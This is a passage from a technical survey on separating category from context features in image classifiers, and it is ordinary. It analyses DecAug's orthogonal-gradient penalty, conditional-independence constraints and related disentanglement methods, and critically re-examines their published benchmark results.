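At $\epsilon = 2$ the shift hides the background completely. At $\epsilon = 100$ the classifier could learn that a negative value means water, and would then misread the unshifted values at test time. Real context features have many dimensions and no fixed length, so finding the right $\epsilon$ takes trial and error.

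### Orthogonal heads that both read the background

With linear heads, it is easy to see what the penalty leaves open. Take labels $y = \pm 1$, a head that computes the score $w^\top z$, and the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-y\,w^\top z})$. The gradient with respect to $z$ is

$$-\frac{y}{1 + e^{\,y\,w^\top z}}\; w$$

which is always a multiple of $w$. For two such heads with weight vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$, the penalty is therefore the same for every image:

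$$\mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{orth}} = \frac{(w_1^\top w_2)^2}{\|w_1\|^2\, \|w_2\|^2}$$

Now suppose that the features are the ideal ones, $z = (a, b)$, and the heads are $w_1 = (1, 1)$ and $w_2 = (1, -1)$. Their dot product is $1 - 1 = 0$, so the penalty is zero. Their scores are:

| Image | $(a, b)$ | Score of head $(1, 1)$ | Score of head $(1, -1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
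| Waterbird on land | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| Landbird on water | (−1, 1) | 0 | −2 |
| Landbird on land | (−1, −1) | −2 | 0 |

Moving the waterbird from water to land lowers the first head's score from 2 to 0, although the bird is the same. Both heads respond to both category and context. So do almost all pairs of perpendicular heads, and rotating a pair together leaves the penalty at zero. The two classification losses therefore have to determine which pair separates category from context, because the penalty alone cannot.

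In this idealised case, both heads are fixed at length 1, and bird and background match in 95% of images, as in Waterbirds. Without the penalty, the category head's loss is lowest when it leans about 38 degrees from the bird axis towards the background axis. The context head leans equally far towards the bird axis, so the two heads are only about 14 degrees apart and each uses a mixture of bird and background features.

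With the penalty at zero, the heads must have the form $(\cos t, \sin t)$ and $(-\sin t, \cos t)$, up to sign. A positive tilt $t$ raises the category head's score on matching images but lowers the context head's score on the same images by the same amount. Write $\ell(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m})$ for the loss of a score $m$ counted in favour of the correct label. The 95% then cancels out of the sum of the two average losses, which becomes

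$$\ell(\cos t + \sin t) + \ell(\cos t - \sin t)$$

This is smallest at $t = 0$, the true split. So the penalty can help find the true split, provided that the context labels name the background and the two losses count equally. If the category loss counts twice as much, both heads turn by about 10 degrees, and the penalty stays at zero. In DecAug, the user has to choose the relative weights.

The calculation also assumes that the backbone outputs $a$ and $b$ on perpendicular axes. If it output $(a, a + b)$ instead, the heads that read only the bird and only the background would be $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 1)$. Their squared cosine is one half, so DecAug would penalize the correct pair. DecAug also trains the backbone, which could in principle learn to put the features on perpendicular axes, but could equally learn to give each branch its own copy of the background.

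### A theorem without the category loss

Bai (2022), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, a master's thesis by DecAug's first author, gives a theoretical argument for orthogonal gradients. It uses a chain of four quantities:

$$X_1 \rightarrow Y \rightarrow X_2 \rightarrow C$$

$X_1$ causes the category label $Y$, which causes $X_2$, which in turn causes the context label $C$. The noise in $X_2$ has variance 1, while $X_1$ and the noise in $Y$ and $C$ have variance $\sigma^2$. Two linear heads predict $Y$ and $C$ from $(x_1, x_2)$. By the theorem, the category head puts zero weight on $x_2$ if the context loss and the orthogonality penalty are both at their minimum.

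The proof is short. The context loss is lowest when the context head is $(0, 1)$, reading only $x_2$. If the category head is $(p, q)$, the penalty is then

$$\frac{q^2}{p^2 + q^2}$$

which is zero only if $q = 0$. This is perhaps the clearest account of how DecAug is meant to work. The context labels reveal which direction carries the context, and the penalty keeps the category head from using it.

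However, the theorem leaves out the category loss, which works against the penalty. In the earlier least-squares example with $\sigma^2 = 10$, the best category head puts a weight of 1/11 on $x_1$ and 10/11 on $x_2$. Its squared error is 0.91 and its penalty is 0.99. Setting $q = 0$ removes the penalty but raises the squared error to 10. The penalty's weight, $\lambda^{\mathrm{orth}}$, would have to exceed about 9 for this second solution to have the lower total loss. The best value on PACS was 0.01. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because DecAug uses a different loss, but a small weight may well leave the gradients far from orthogonal. Neither the paper nor the thesis reports the angles between the gradients in the trained networks.

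### Results on three datasets

Bai and colleagues tested DecAug on Colored MNIST, PACS and NICO, with these accuracies in per cent:

| | Colored MNIST | PACS | NICO, animals | NICO, vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1 | 79.05 | 75.87 | 74.52 |
| IRM | 66.9 | 75.92 | 59.17 | 62.00 |
| REx | 68.7 | 77.80 | 74.31 | 66.20 |
| JiGen | 11.9 | 80.51 | 84.95 | 79.45 |
| DecAug | 69.6 | 82.39 | 85.23 | 80.12 |

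IRM, the method from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, penalises a network if the best final classifier would differ between training environments. REx aims for low loss on the worst combination of environments. JiGen trains a network both to classify images and to solve jigsaw puzzles made from them. Each of these methods does well on some of the datasets and badly on others. DecAug comes first on all of them, which Bai and colleagues present as its main achievement.

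On Colored MNIST, DecAug reaches 69.6%, close to the 73.0% of a network that sees only grey digits. But Bai and colleagues added DecAug to IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, and did not report results for DecAug without it. IRM alone reaches 66.9%, so most of the 52-point gain over ERM could come from IRM. The remaining 2.7 points are about the size of the standard deviations, which are 2.0 for DecAug and 2.5 for IRM.

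The context labels add to the doubt. For Colored MNIST and PACS, the context label is the number of the training environment. In Colored MNIST, both environments contain red and green digits in about equal numbers, so this number doesn't indicate a digit's colour. The environments differ only in how often colour agrees with the category label, which is 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Since a digit's shape matches its category label in 75% of cases, colour matches shape in 65% of images in the first environment and 70% in the second. The best possible rule for guessing the environment of a new image is therefore right only 52.5% of the time, and it has to combine colour and shape. A context head trained on these labels has almost nothing to learn, and what little it can learn doesn't separate colour from shape. It is hard to see how the gradient penalty could have removed colour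 from the category features here.

On PACS, more than half of DecAug's gain over ERM comes from sketches, where accuracy rises from 67.74% to 75.64%. It rises from 74.86% to 79.61% on cartoons and from 77.85% to 79.00% on art paintings, but falls slightly on photos. Bai and colleagues took their ERM baseline from the JiGen paper. Ye and colleagues, five of whom also worked on DecAug, later trained the same architecture, a ResNet-18, with ERM and got an average of 81.5%, which would reduce DecAug's lead from 3.3 points to 0.9. They also tested RSC, a method that suppresses the features a network relies on most, and it reached 82.8%, slightly above DecAug's published score. The training details differ between the two papers, so these scores don't show that RSC is better than DecAug, but the ERM baseline in the DecAug table looks weak.

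On NICO, DecAug beats ERM by 9.4 points on animals and 5.6 on vehicles, but it beats JiGen by only 0.3 and 0.7. JiGen uses no context labels and does not split the representation, so a network can evidently get nearly all of the gain over ERM without separating features. The PACS and NICO tables have no error bars, and a lead of 0.3 points could easily be due to chance.

Some of the other scores on NICO are doubtful. The table lists DANN at 75.59% on animals and 72.23% on vehicles, but the text lists 64.77% and 58.16%. The text also describes DANN's results as similar to IRM's, which is true only of the second pair. The published conference version still contains both pairs. In the thesis, Bai lists IRM at 69.63% on animals, ten points higher than in the paper, perhaps after new tuning. The thesis's NICO table omits JiGen, although the thesis's text still names it as the runner-up.

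Other groups' experiments agree only partly with this ranking. *NICO++* (2022) introduces a successor to NICO and compares methods on it over three runs each. JiGen again beats IRM, but by only 5.8 points in one split and 2.8 in another, compared with 26 on NICO animals. *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) leaves out CNBB, the method that came with NICO, because CNBB's loss harmed ResNets and the researchers could not find settings that worked. Bai and colleagues, however, report CNBB above ERM on both halves of NICO, using what they describe as a ResNet-18 backbone.

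### How the settings were chosen

DecAug has at least four settings to tune: the three loss weights and the size of the perturbation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method of this kind is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and the DecAug paper does not give one for PACS. Bai's thesis does describe the tuning for VLCS, a dataset of photographs from four collections. Bai tried ten random settings for each method, kept the ones with the best test accuracy, and reported the mean of three further runs. The thesis describes the tuning on NICO as similar.

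This procedure treats all the methods alike, but it gives each of them information about the test images, and a method with more settings may gain more from it. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu (2024) identifies two ways such benchmarks can leak test information. One is choosing models by test accuracy, and the other is supervised pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Bai used backbones pretrained this way for PACS and VLCS.

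On VLCS, DecAug averaged 77.84% and ERM 74.80%. The next best method after DecAug was CuMix, which trains on mixtures of images from different domains and averaged 76.74%. The thesis adds Rotated MNIST, in which the test digits are rotated by an angle absent from training. DecAug scored 53.87% there and ERM 52.84%, with standard deviations of about one point. Guessing would score about 50% on this two-class task, so all the methods failed and their ranking means little.

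### Which parts of DecAug matter

For PACS, the paper and the thesis also report what happens when one part of DecAug is missing or replaced:

| Variant | Average accuracy on PACS, per cent |
|---|---|
| Full DecAug | 82.39 |
| Domain-adversarial loss instead of the gradient penalty | 81.00 |
| No gradient penalty | 80.77 |
| Context features not joined to the category features | 80.61 |
| Orthogonality between features instead of gradients | 79.90 |
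| No perturbation of the context features | 79.64 |
| Two heads on a shared backbone, without the other parts | 77.06 |

The perturbation contributes most, 2.75 points, and the gradient penalty least, 1.62. About half of the penalty's contribution comes from sketches, where accuracy falls from 75.64% to 72.13% without it. Bai and colleagues conclude that accuracy rises with the penalty's weight. They report 80.76% at a weight of 0.0005, 81.83% at 0.001 and 82.39% at 0.01. The smallest weight made no difference compared with using no penalty. They report no results for weights above 0.01, so it is unclear whether a larger weight would raise or lower accuracy.

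The variant without joining is the closest to a pure split. It keeps the gradient penalty, but the category branch presumably predicts alone, and the perturbation no longer affects the category prediction because it acts only through the joined features. This variant scores 80.61%, which is 1.8 points below full DecAug and also below the 81.5% that Ye and colleagues got from plain ERM. Joining the context features without perturbing them lowers the score to 79.64%. Using context features for the category prediction therefore seems to help only when they are perturbed, and to hurt otherwise. If that pattern is real, much of DecAug's benefit comes from training on distorted context features, which is a form of data augmentation.

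In the last row, by contrast, the two-head network without the penalty, the perturbation or the joining reaches 77.06%, which is below ERM. If the variant without joining differs from this network only in having the gradient penalty, the penalty alone adds 3.5 points, but the thesis doesn't describe the two runs in enough detail to be sure.

Making the features orthogonal instead of the gradients gives 79.90%, which is lower than using no orthogonality. Bai and colleagues don't give the formula for this variant, so it is unclear whether it compares the two parts of each image's representation or, like DSN, their values across a batch. Either way, the result suggests that orthogonality constraints are not interchangeable.

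The size of the perturbation matters more than any single part:

| Maximum length $\epsilon$ | Average accuracy on PACS, per cent |
|---|---|
| No perturbation | 79.64 |
| 0.01 | 79.36 |
| 1 | 82.39 |
| 10 | 80.55 |
| 100 | 73.07 |
| 1000 | 61.86 |

With $\epsilon = 100$, DecAug is six points worse than ERM. This decline is consistent with the one-number example, where too large a shift makes the context readable again with its sign reversed, but a shift this large could also disrupt training. Even at $\epsilon = 10$, accuracy is below that of DecAug without the gradient penalty. Anyone applying DecAug to a new problem without test labels would need another way to choose the shift size.

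These figures have no error bars. In the benchmark by Ye and colleagues, the error bars for PACS were mostly between 0.1 and 0.6 points, for averages over three series of runs. The effect of an overlong perturbation is much larger than that. Gaps of one or two points between individual figures are less reliable.

### The claim about unseen combinations

Bai and colleagues write that DecAug "generalizes to unseen combinations of foregrounds and backgrounds". They base this on saliency maps, which mark the pixels a network's output is most sensitive to. In their examples, the category branch responds mainly to the object, while the context branch is "also sensitive" to the background, so it responds to both. The maps cover a handful of images, and Bai and colleagues do not measure how much the category prediction changes when the background changes.

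The thesis adds a t-SNE plot, which arranges high-dimensional features on a flat map so that similar ones lie close together. Bai reports that the categories are mixed together on the map of the context features, and concludes that these features contain little information about the category. The map is weak evidence for this, because a classifier might still find the category in the full set of features. The plot also tests only for category information in the context features, which does little harm. Classifiers fail on new backgrounds because of context information in the category features.

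The accuracy results don't test the claim either, because none of the three tests targets withheld combinations. The NICO test contexts for animals include "in hand", "in street", "in hole" and "on road", none of which occurs in training with any animal. A dog on a road is therefore an unseen combination only in the loose sense that the road itself is new.

DecAug might still do well on such a test. The gradient penalty needs no examples of the missing pairings, and the perturbation pushes each image's context features towards some other context, which might substitute for those examples. These experiments don't show whether a shift along one gradient makes the features of a dog on grass resemble those of a dog on snow.

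### Later work

No other group seems to have published a re-run of DecAug under a common protocol. Ye and colleagues cite it as an example of "gradient orthogonalization" but do not include it in their benchmark, where no method consistently beat ERM on both kinds of shift. DecAug would be an exception if its published results held up there. *The Two Dimensions of Worst-case Training and the Integrated Effect* (2022) adopts Ye and colleagues' scoring system and reports that its own method, W2D, is the only one to beat ERM consistently on both kinds of shift.

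DecAug's particular constraint, orthogonal gradients with respect to shared features, also appears to have had few successors. Research on multi-task learning does adjust gradients, but Bai points out that those are gradients with respect to the network's parameters, and that the aim there is a good compromise between tasks. Later methods for separating category from context have mostly gone back to constraints on the features themselves:

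- *A Style and Semantic Memory Mechanism for Domain Generalization* (2021) uses the same matrix product as DSN, $\|H_c^\top H_s\|_F^2$, with semantic features in one matrix and style features in the other. It therefore inherits DSN's difficulty with correlated training data.
- *Cross-Branch Orthogonality for Improved Generalization in Face Deepfake Detection* (2025) applies a similar penalty to the outputs of two learned projections, and again between three branches of a network that detects manipulated faces.
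- *Disentangling Content from Style to Overcome Shortcut Learning* (2025) estimates a content direction $v_c$ and defines style as whatever remains of the representation at right angles to it. The paper describes this remainder as independent of the content direction, which a right angle alone does not guarantee.
- Pei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning domain-invariant features through channel-level sparsification for Out-Of Distribution Generalization*, use no right angles at all. They select feature channels with masks, and train the network so that its features share little information with the domain label and much with the category label.

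## Conditional independence between the two parts

DSN and many later methods train the two parts of a representation to be uncorrelated or independent across the training images. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, showed that this is the wrong target when category and context are correlated in training, because two independent parts cannot both keep all the information about what they represent. They proposed making the parts independent only among images that share a label. The idea came from research on disentanglement, which had first tried to separate the factors behind an image without labels.

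### Separating factors without labels

A representation is disentangled if changing one factor of the image, such as the size of an object, changes only one part of the representation. Most attempts to learn such representations without labels used variational autoencoders (VAEs). These networks compress an image into a short code and reconstruct the image from it, while keeping the codes close to a simple distribution whose coordinates are independent.

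Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unsupervised learning cannot in general separate the underlying features without further assumptions. Suppose that size and brightness are independent and follow normal distributions with the same variance. Plotted together, they form a round cloud of points that stays the same when rotated by 45 degrees. A model that stores "size plus brightness" and "size minus brightness" therefore fits the images exactly as well as one that stores size and brightness. More generally, for any smooth distribution with independent coordinates, there are infinitely many ways to mix the coordinates completely without changing the distribution.

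Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six VAE methods on seven datasets. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. They found no reliable way to pick good models without labels.

Standard datasets in this field contain every combination of factors equally often. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, 2020) introduced correlations between factors and trained 4,260 models. Their motivating example is foot length and body height. A VAE that stored the two in separate, independent coordinates would often generate tall people with tiny feet, who are very rare in the data, so it would fit the data worse than a VAE that mixed the two. Träuble and colleagues proved that a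 model of this type can match correlated data perfectly only if it is entangled.

As expected, when two factors were strongly correlated, one coordinate in the trained models typically followed their common trend and another followed the deviations from it. On Shapes3D, a dataset of simple rendered scenes, the entanglement score for object size and viewing angle rose from 0.08 without correlation to 0.38 at the strongest correlation, while the typical score for other pairs stayed near 0.09. The effect was much smaller on two other datasets, where the scores rose from 0.11 to 0.17 and from 0.16 to 0.20.

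Träuble and colleagues found that some supervision helped. Correcting a trained model with 100 labelled images lowered its score from 0.38 to 0.17, while using 10,000 lowered it only to 0.15. Training on pairs of images that differed in a single factor often gave perfect disentanglement. Funke and colleagues then studied the case where every training image has labels for both factors.

### Why independent codes lose information

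The argument uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy $H(s)$ measures, in bits, how uncertain a label $s$ is. The mutual information of $x$ and $y$ measures how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other:

$$I(x; y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\, \log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The mutual information $I(x; y)$ is zero exactly when $x$ and $y$ are independent. If a code $z$ determines the label $s$, then $I(z; s) = H(s)$, the largest possible value. In the Waterbirds training set, the bird type has an entropy of 0.78 bits, the background has an entropy of 0.82 bits, and their mutual information is 0.54 bits.

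Let $s_1$ be the category, $s_2$ the context, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ the codes meant for them. Proposition 3.1 of Funke and colleagues is that if $I(s_1; s_2) > 0$ and $I(z_1; z_2) = 0$, then $I(z_k; s_k) < H(s_k)$ for at least one of the two. Their proof works through the information shared among all four variables, but for discrete labels there is a shorter one:

1. Suppose that neither code loses anything. Then $z_1$ determines the category and $z_2$ determines the context.
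2. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent, anything computed from $z_1$ alone is independent of anything computed from $z_2$ alone.
3. The category and the context are therefore independent, which contradicts $I(s_1; s_2) > 0$.

A similar argument gives the size of the loss. What two independent codes reveal about the pair of labels adds up without overlap, so the total cannot exceed the entropy of the pair:

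$$I(z_1; s_1) + I(z_2; s_2) \;\le\; H(s_1, s_2) \;=\; H(s_1) + H(s_2) - I(s_1; s_2)$$

The codes together must lose at least as much information as the labels share. On Waterbirds, that minimum loss is 0.54 of 1.61 bits, about a third.

The proposition does not specify which code loses information. A complete category code and an empty context code would satisfy the constraint, and would suit a user who only wants to classify birds. But a category code that had lost much of the information about the bird would satisfy it too, and if both heads have to predict their labels well, training is likely to make both codes lose some information. Penalties on correlation within a batch, like DSN's, have the same problem to the extent that they make the codes independent.

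Researchers still use the unconditional constraint. *MIMM-X* (2025), a method for medical images, minimises the mutual information between the features for the main task and those for several spurious factors. *Learning Invariant Modality Representation for Robust Multimodal Learning* (2026) also aims to minimise mutual information, between invariant and spurious features, but uses zero linear correlation as a substitute that takes less computation.

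### Conditioning on the label

Conditional mutual information is the mutual information that remains, on average, once a third variable is known:

$$I(z_1; z_2 \mid s) = \sum_{v} p(s = v)\; I(z_1; z_2 \mid s = v)$$

Funke and colleagues illustrate conditional independence with the well-known link between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates per head. Wealth explains much of the link, so chocolate consumption predicts Nobel prizes less well among equally wealthy countries.

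For category and context, they require both

$$I(z_1; z_2 \mid s_1) = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad I(z_1; z_2 \mid s_2) = 0$$

in addition to the usual classification losses. The ideal Waterbirds codes, $z_1 = a$ for the bird and $z_2 = b$ for the background, meet both conditions however strongly bird and background are correlated. Among waterbirds $a$ is always +1, and a constant cannot vary with anything. The same holds for $b$ among images with a water background.

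The conditions also detect two failures that can occur even when both heads score well. If both codes contain only the background, they still agree among waterbirds, which violates the first condition by 0.29 bits. If both contain only the bird, the second condition is violated by 0.24 bits. These amounts are small because they come entirely from the 240 images with an unusual background.

When the context code is complete, $z_2$ determines the background. The first condition makes $z_1$ independent of $z_2$ among waterbirds, so $z_1$ is also independent of the background among them. The category head must then be equally accurate on waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water. Changing how often each background occurs would therefore leave its accuracy on waterbirds unchanged, which is the property that tests like Waterbirds check for.

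The reasoning behind the two conditions assumes that category and context are correlated only through a common cause, and that each affects its own code with separate noise. Fixing either label then breaks the only connection between the codes. Photographs may not meet these assumptions. Poor lighting, for example, could blur both the bird and the background, making even good codes somewhat dependent among images with the same label.

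### A regression with two attributes

Funke and colleagues compare the constraints on a problem small enough to solve exactly. Two attributes $s_1$ and $s_2$ have mean zero, variance one and a correlation of 0.8 in training. The model observes each with some noise, $x_1 = s_1 + n_1$ and $x_2 = s_2 + n_2$, and has to recover both. In the test data the attributes are uncorrelated. The published noise variance is 0.01, but plain regression would then explain 99% of the training variance. A noise variance of 0.1 reproduces the published results:

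| | Plain regression | With independence | With conditional independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained in training, per cent | 91.9 | 69.8 | 90.9 |
| Variance explained at test, per cent | 87.6 | 65.0 | 90.9 |
| Weights on $(x_1, x_2)$ for predicting $s_1$ | (0.81, 0.14) | (1.07, −0.46) | (1, 0) |
| Weights on $(x_1, x_2)$ for predicting $s_2$ | (0.14, 0.81) | (−0.46, 1.07) | (0, 1) |
| Cosine between the two sets of weights | 0.34 | −0.73 | 0 |

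Plain regression uses $x_2$ to help predict $s_1$. This improves predictions in training, because $x_1$ is noisy and $s_2$ is correlated with $s_1$. At test, $s_2$ no longer helps predict $s_1$, so accuracy drops. Without noise, plain regression would ignore $x_2$ and accuracy would not drop. Reliance on context can therefore come from noise as well as from a preference for simple cues.

Requiring independence worsens the results on both sets. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.73 in training, so the model has to subtract part of each input from the other to make its predictions uncorrelated. The two weight vectors end up with a cosine of −0.73, an angle of about 137 degrees. Regression without the constraint leaves them about 70 degrees apart, which is closer to a right angle. Penalising correlation may therefore make the directions less orthogonal.

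Conditional independence leads to the right angle. Write $w_{11}$ and $w_{12}$ for the weights of the first code on $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $w_{21}$ and $w_{22}$ for those of the second. Fixing $s_1$ leaves $x_1$ with a variance of 0.1, all of it noise, and $x_2$ with a variance of 0.46, and removes the correlation between them. Fixing $s_2$ swaps the two variances. The codes are then conditionally independent if

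$$0.1\, w_{11}w_{21} + 0.46\, w_{12}w_{22} = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.46\, w_{11}w_{21} + 0.1\, w_{12}w_{22} = 0$$

Both equations hold only if $w_{11}w_{21} = 0$ and $w_{12}w_{22} = 0$, so neither input can feed both codes. The regression loss then assigns $x_1$ to the first code and $x_2$ to the second. Either equation alone would still allow mixtures.

The weights of exactly 1 in the last column explain 90.0% of the variance. Multiplying them by 1/1.1, the usual correction for noise, raises this to the published 90.9% and leaves the angle unchanged. That is one percentage point less than plain regression achieves in training, because these weights don't use a cue that was useful there.

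Funke and colleagues state the result more generally for inputs that are a mixture $x = As + n$, and take the best conditionally independent solution to be the inverse, $A^{-1}$. With the same amount of independent noise on each input, the inverse gives exact conditional independence only if the rows of $A^{-1}$ are at right angles. Suppose the inputs are $x_1 = s_1 + n_1$ and $x_2 = s_1 + s_2 + n_2$. The inverse recovers $s_2$ by computing $x_2 - x_1 = s_2 + n_2 - n_1$, so both codes contain the noise $n_1$ and remain correlated even when $s_1$ is fixed. The conflict is minor if the noise is small, but conditional independence can also rule out a correct split when the network stores the two attributes along axes that are not at right angles.

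### Shuffling codes among images that share a label

For a neural network nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, so Funke and colleagues train a second network, the discriminator, to detect violations. On Waterbirds, one training step would go as follows:

1. The encoder turns a batch of images into pairs of codes $(z_1, z_2)$.
2. Among the waterbirds in the batch, the method keeps each $z_1$ in place and shuffles the $z_2$ codes, so that a bird receives the context code of another waterbird. It does the same among the landbirds.
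3. The discriminator receives original and shuffled pairs, along with the label they share, and learns to tell them apart.
4. The encoder learns to make the discriminator fail, while two linear heads learn to predict category and context from their own codes.
5. The method repeats this with the roles reversed, shuffling the codes among images with the same background.

If the category code contains traces of the background, those traces match the context code in the original pairs but not in some of the shuffled pairs. For instance, shuffling might pair a waterbird code that contains a trace of forest with a context code for water. Once the discriminator can distinguish original pairs from shuffled ones no better than chance, the codes are conditionally independent as far as the discriminator can detect. The unconditional version is the same except that it shuffles codes across the whole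 batch instead of within each category.

Only the unusual pairings provide evidence that the background has leaked into the category codes, and they are scarce. Funke and colleagues used batches of 100 in their image experiments. A random batch of that size from Waterbirds would contain about one waterbird on land, so the discriminator would rarely be able to detect leakage into the waterbird codes.

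### Experiments on digits and faces

The first image experiment used pairs of handwritten digits, each a 3 or an 8, with the left digit as one attribute and the right digit as the other. In training the two digits usually matched. Funke and colleagues covered parts of each digit with grey patches, because a network can easily classify clean digits without relying much on the correlation. At test time they varied the correlation, going as far as data in which the digits never matched. Ordinary training and unconditional independence both failed when the correlation changed, while conditional independence kept accuracy much steadier. The patches were applied to each digit separately, so this experiment also fits the assumption of separate noise.

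An experiment with artificial data and up to ten attributes is weaker evidence for the method, because Funke and colleagues did not train the conditional version that did well in it. They inserted the known correct solution, then checked that a discriminator could not beat chance on it.

The most realistic test used CelebA portraits, with gender and smiling as the attributes. Funke and colleagues selected training images so that the correlation was 0.8, with most men smiling and most women not. They chose learning rates on validation images with the same correlation, so the tuning did not use the shifted test data. Errors on the validation images, in per cent, were:

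| | Non-smiling women (common) | Smiling men (common) | Smiling women (rare) | Non-smiling men (rare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4 | 5 | 33 | 49 |
| Independence | 24 | 28 | 11 | 26 |
| Conditional independence | 9 | 9 | 19 | 25 |

Conditional independence reduces the error on non-smiling men from 49% to 25%. Unconditional independence does almost as well on that group, with 26%, and better on smiling women, but it raises errors in the common groups from 4 or 5% to 24% and 28%. With all four groups weighted equally, the average error is about 23% for ordinary training, 22% for unconditional independence and 16% for conditional independence.

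The regression weights may explain this pattern. Suppose they are used to classify attributes coded as +1 and −1. The weights from unconditional independence give a score of 1.07 − 0.46 = 0.61 for a common pair (1, 1) and 1.53 for a rare pair (1, −1). Noise more easily changes the sign of a low score, so common pairs are misclassified more often. Plain regression has the opposite bias, with 0.95 for the common pair and 0.67 for the rare one, and the conditional solution gives 1 for both. Unconditional independence overcorrects, which can look like robustness when the test set consists mostly of rare pairs. Funke and colleagues make a similar point about the apparently good results of unconditional independence on test faces with the correlation reversed.

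Exact conditional independence should make common and rare pairings about equally hard, but the error rates were 9% on the common groups and 19% and 25% on the rare ones. The trained codes must still have been dependent, at least on new images. The encoder was also small, with three layers of 50 units, and the images were 64 by 64 pixels, so the results may not carry over to a large pretrained backbone. Funke and colleagues did not compare their method with group DRO, which uses the same labels and needs no split.

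The method works fairly well when some labels are missing. Each round of shuffling needs only one of the two labels, so an image with a known gender and an unknown expression is still useful. When Funke and colleagues reduced the labels for each attribute from 10,260 to as few as 513, conditional independence still did better under correlation shift than the two alternatives.

### Limits of the conditional constraint

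Shuffling requires labels for both category and context, and these must be discrete because hardly any two images share the same value of a continuous attribute. It also becomes more demanding as the number of attributes and values grows. Above all, the user must know in advance which correlation to ignore. Funke and colleagues say this is clear in fairness, since a prediction should not depend on a person's race or gender. In other cases, a correlation may be stable, and removing it would only lower accuracy.

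Withholding a combination of category and background from training removes evidence the constraint depends on. Without the 56 waterbirds on land, all waterbirds in training have a water background, so shuffling their context codes only swaps one water background for another. Landbirds still appear on both backgrounds, so the encoder still has to remove the background from their category codes. It may do the same for a waterbird on land, but the constraint does not require it. If landbirds on water are also missing, both conditions hold even when the two codes encode only the background.

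Conditional independence is also weaker than the stability a split should provide, which is that the classifier's answer for a given bird stays the same when only the background changes. For example, a classifier might recognise waterbirds facing left only on water and waterbirds facing right only on land. If half of the waterbirds on each background face each way, the classifier recognises half of them on water and half on land, so its answer is independent of the background among waterbirds. But swapping the background would change its answer for every waterbird.

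The stronger property is called counterfactual invariance. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) shows that conditional independence conditions of this kind are necessary for it but not sufficient, though it reports that enforcing them works well in practice. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows that conditional independence does not indicate how close a predictor is to being counterfactually invariant. Measuring accuracy by group therefore can't replace directly testing the same object on different backgrounds.

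### Later conditional methods

Two later methods remove the need for discrete labels. Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, handle continuous variables by fitting a regression and requiring the learned features to be independent of its residuals. Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, train agents on control tasks using images in which an object's colour is correlated with, for example, the position of its joints. They condition each feature on its own previous value and the agent's last action, and shuffle among the nearest neighbours instead of exact matches. When the correlation changed, their agents scored on average 77% higher than agents trained with the same algorithm without the constraint.

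*CAD-VAE* (2025) adds a third code for the information that the label and a sensitive attribute share, and conditions on that code. But the label predictor also takes this code as input, so background information stored there could still affect the prediction.

*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) relaxes independence in another way. It requires only that every value of one code can occur with every value of the other, however rarely. The ideal Waterbirds codes meet this requirement because all four combinations of bird type and background occur in the data. If one combination is withheld, the ideal codes no longer meet the requirement, and a method that enforced it strictly would have to distort them.

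*Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (Hu and Chen, 2026) presents the most serious challenge to conditioning on the label. Categories have subtypes, which the paper calls modes, and a subtype can be correlated with the context even among images with the same label. One of the paper's datasets divides dogs into working dogs and pets, photographed indoors or outdoors. If some breeds of pet appear mostly indoors, then among pets, a code that identifies the breed cannot be independent of the background. This follows from applying the proof of Proposition 3.1 within a category. A code containing only "pet" or "working dog" would still be independent of the background given the label, but a network may need to recognise the breed to produce that code.

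Hu and Chen's remedy, CoDID, groups the images of each category into clusters during training and conditions on the cluster instead of the label. They compared it with other methods on three image datasets that they built to contain such hidden correlations, with the correlations reversed at test. Accuracies in per cent were:

| | Digits, odd or even | Clothing, sporty or chic | Dogs, working or pet |
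|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.2 | 77.8 | 55.6 |
| Independence | 56.9 | 62.1 | 52.3 |
| Conditional on the label | 58.5 | 61.8 | 53.0 |
| CoDID | 85.2 | 84.1 | 68.3 |

The method of Funke and colleagues does worse than ordinary training on all three datasets and performs about the same as enforcing unconditional independence. It also loses accuracy when the test data have the same correlations as the training data. On digits, accuracy falls from 95.4% to 70.9%, as expected if the constraint removed information about the digit itself. These datasets are a deliberately hard case, and Hu and Chen ran the competing methods themselves. But real categories nearly always have subtypes, and they seem unlikely to all appear equally often in every context.

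It is less certain that CoDID succeeds by finding the true subtypes. On the dogs, its clusters matched the breeds with only 26% accuracy, yet it classified the dogs almost 13 points better than ordinary training. CoDID also redraws the image from both codes and learns how strongly to weight each shuffled pair, and either could account for part of the gain.

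## Joint subspace estimation on a trained network

DSN, DecAug and the conditional methods all shape a network's features during training. Concept removal edits the features of a trained network. The backbone stays frozen, a projection removes the context from each feature vector, and a new linear head learns the category from what is left. This takes little compute because only small linear models need fitting. But when category and context are correlated, the usual ways of finding the context also pick up part of the category, so the projection removes that part too.

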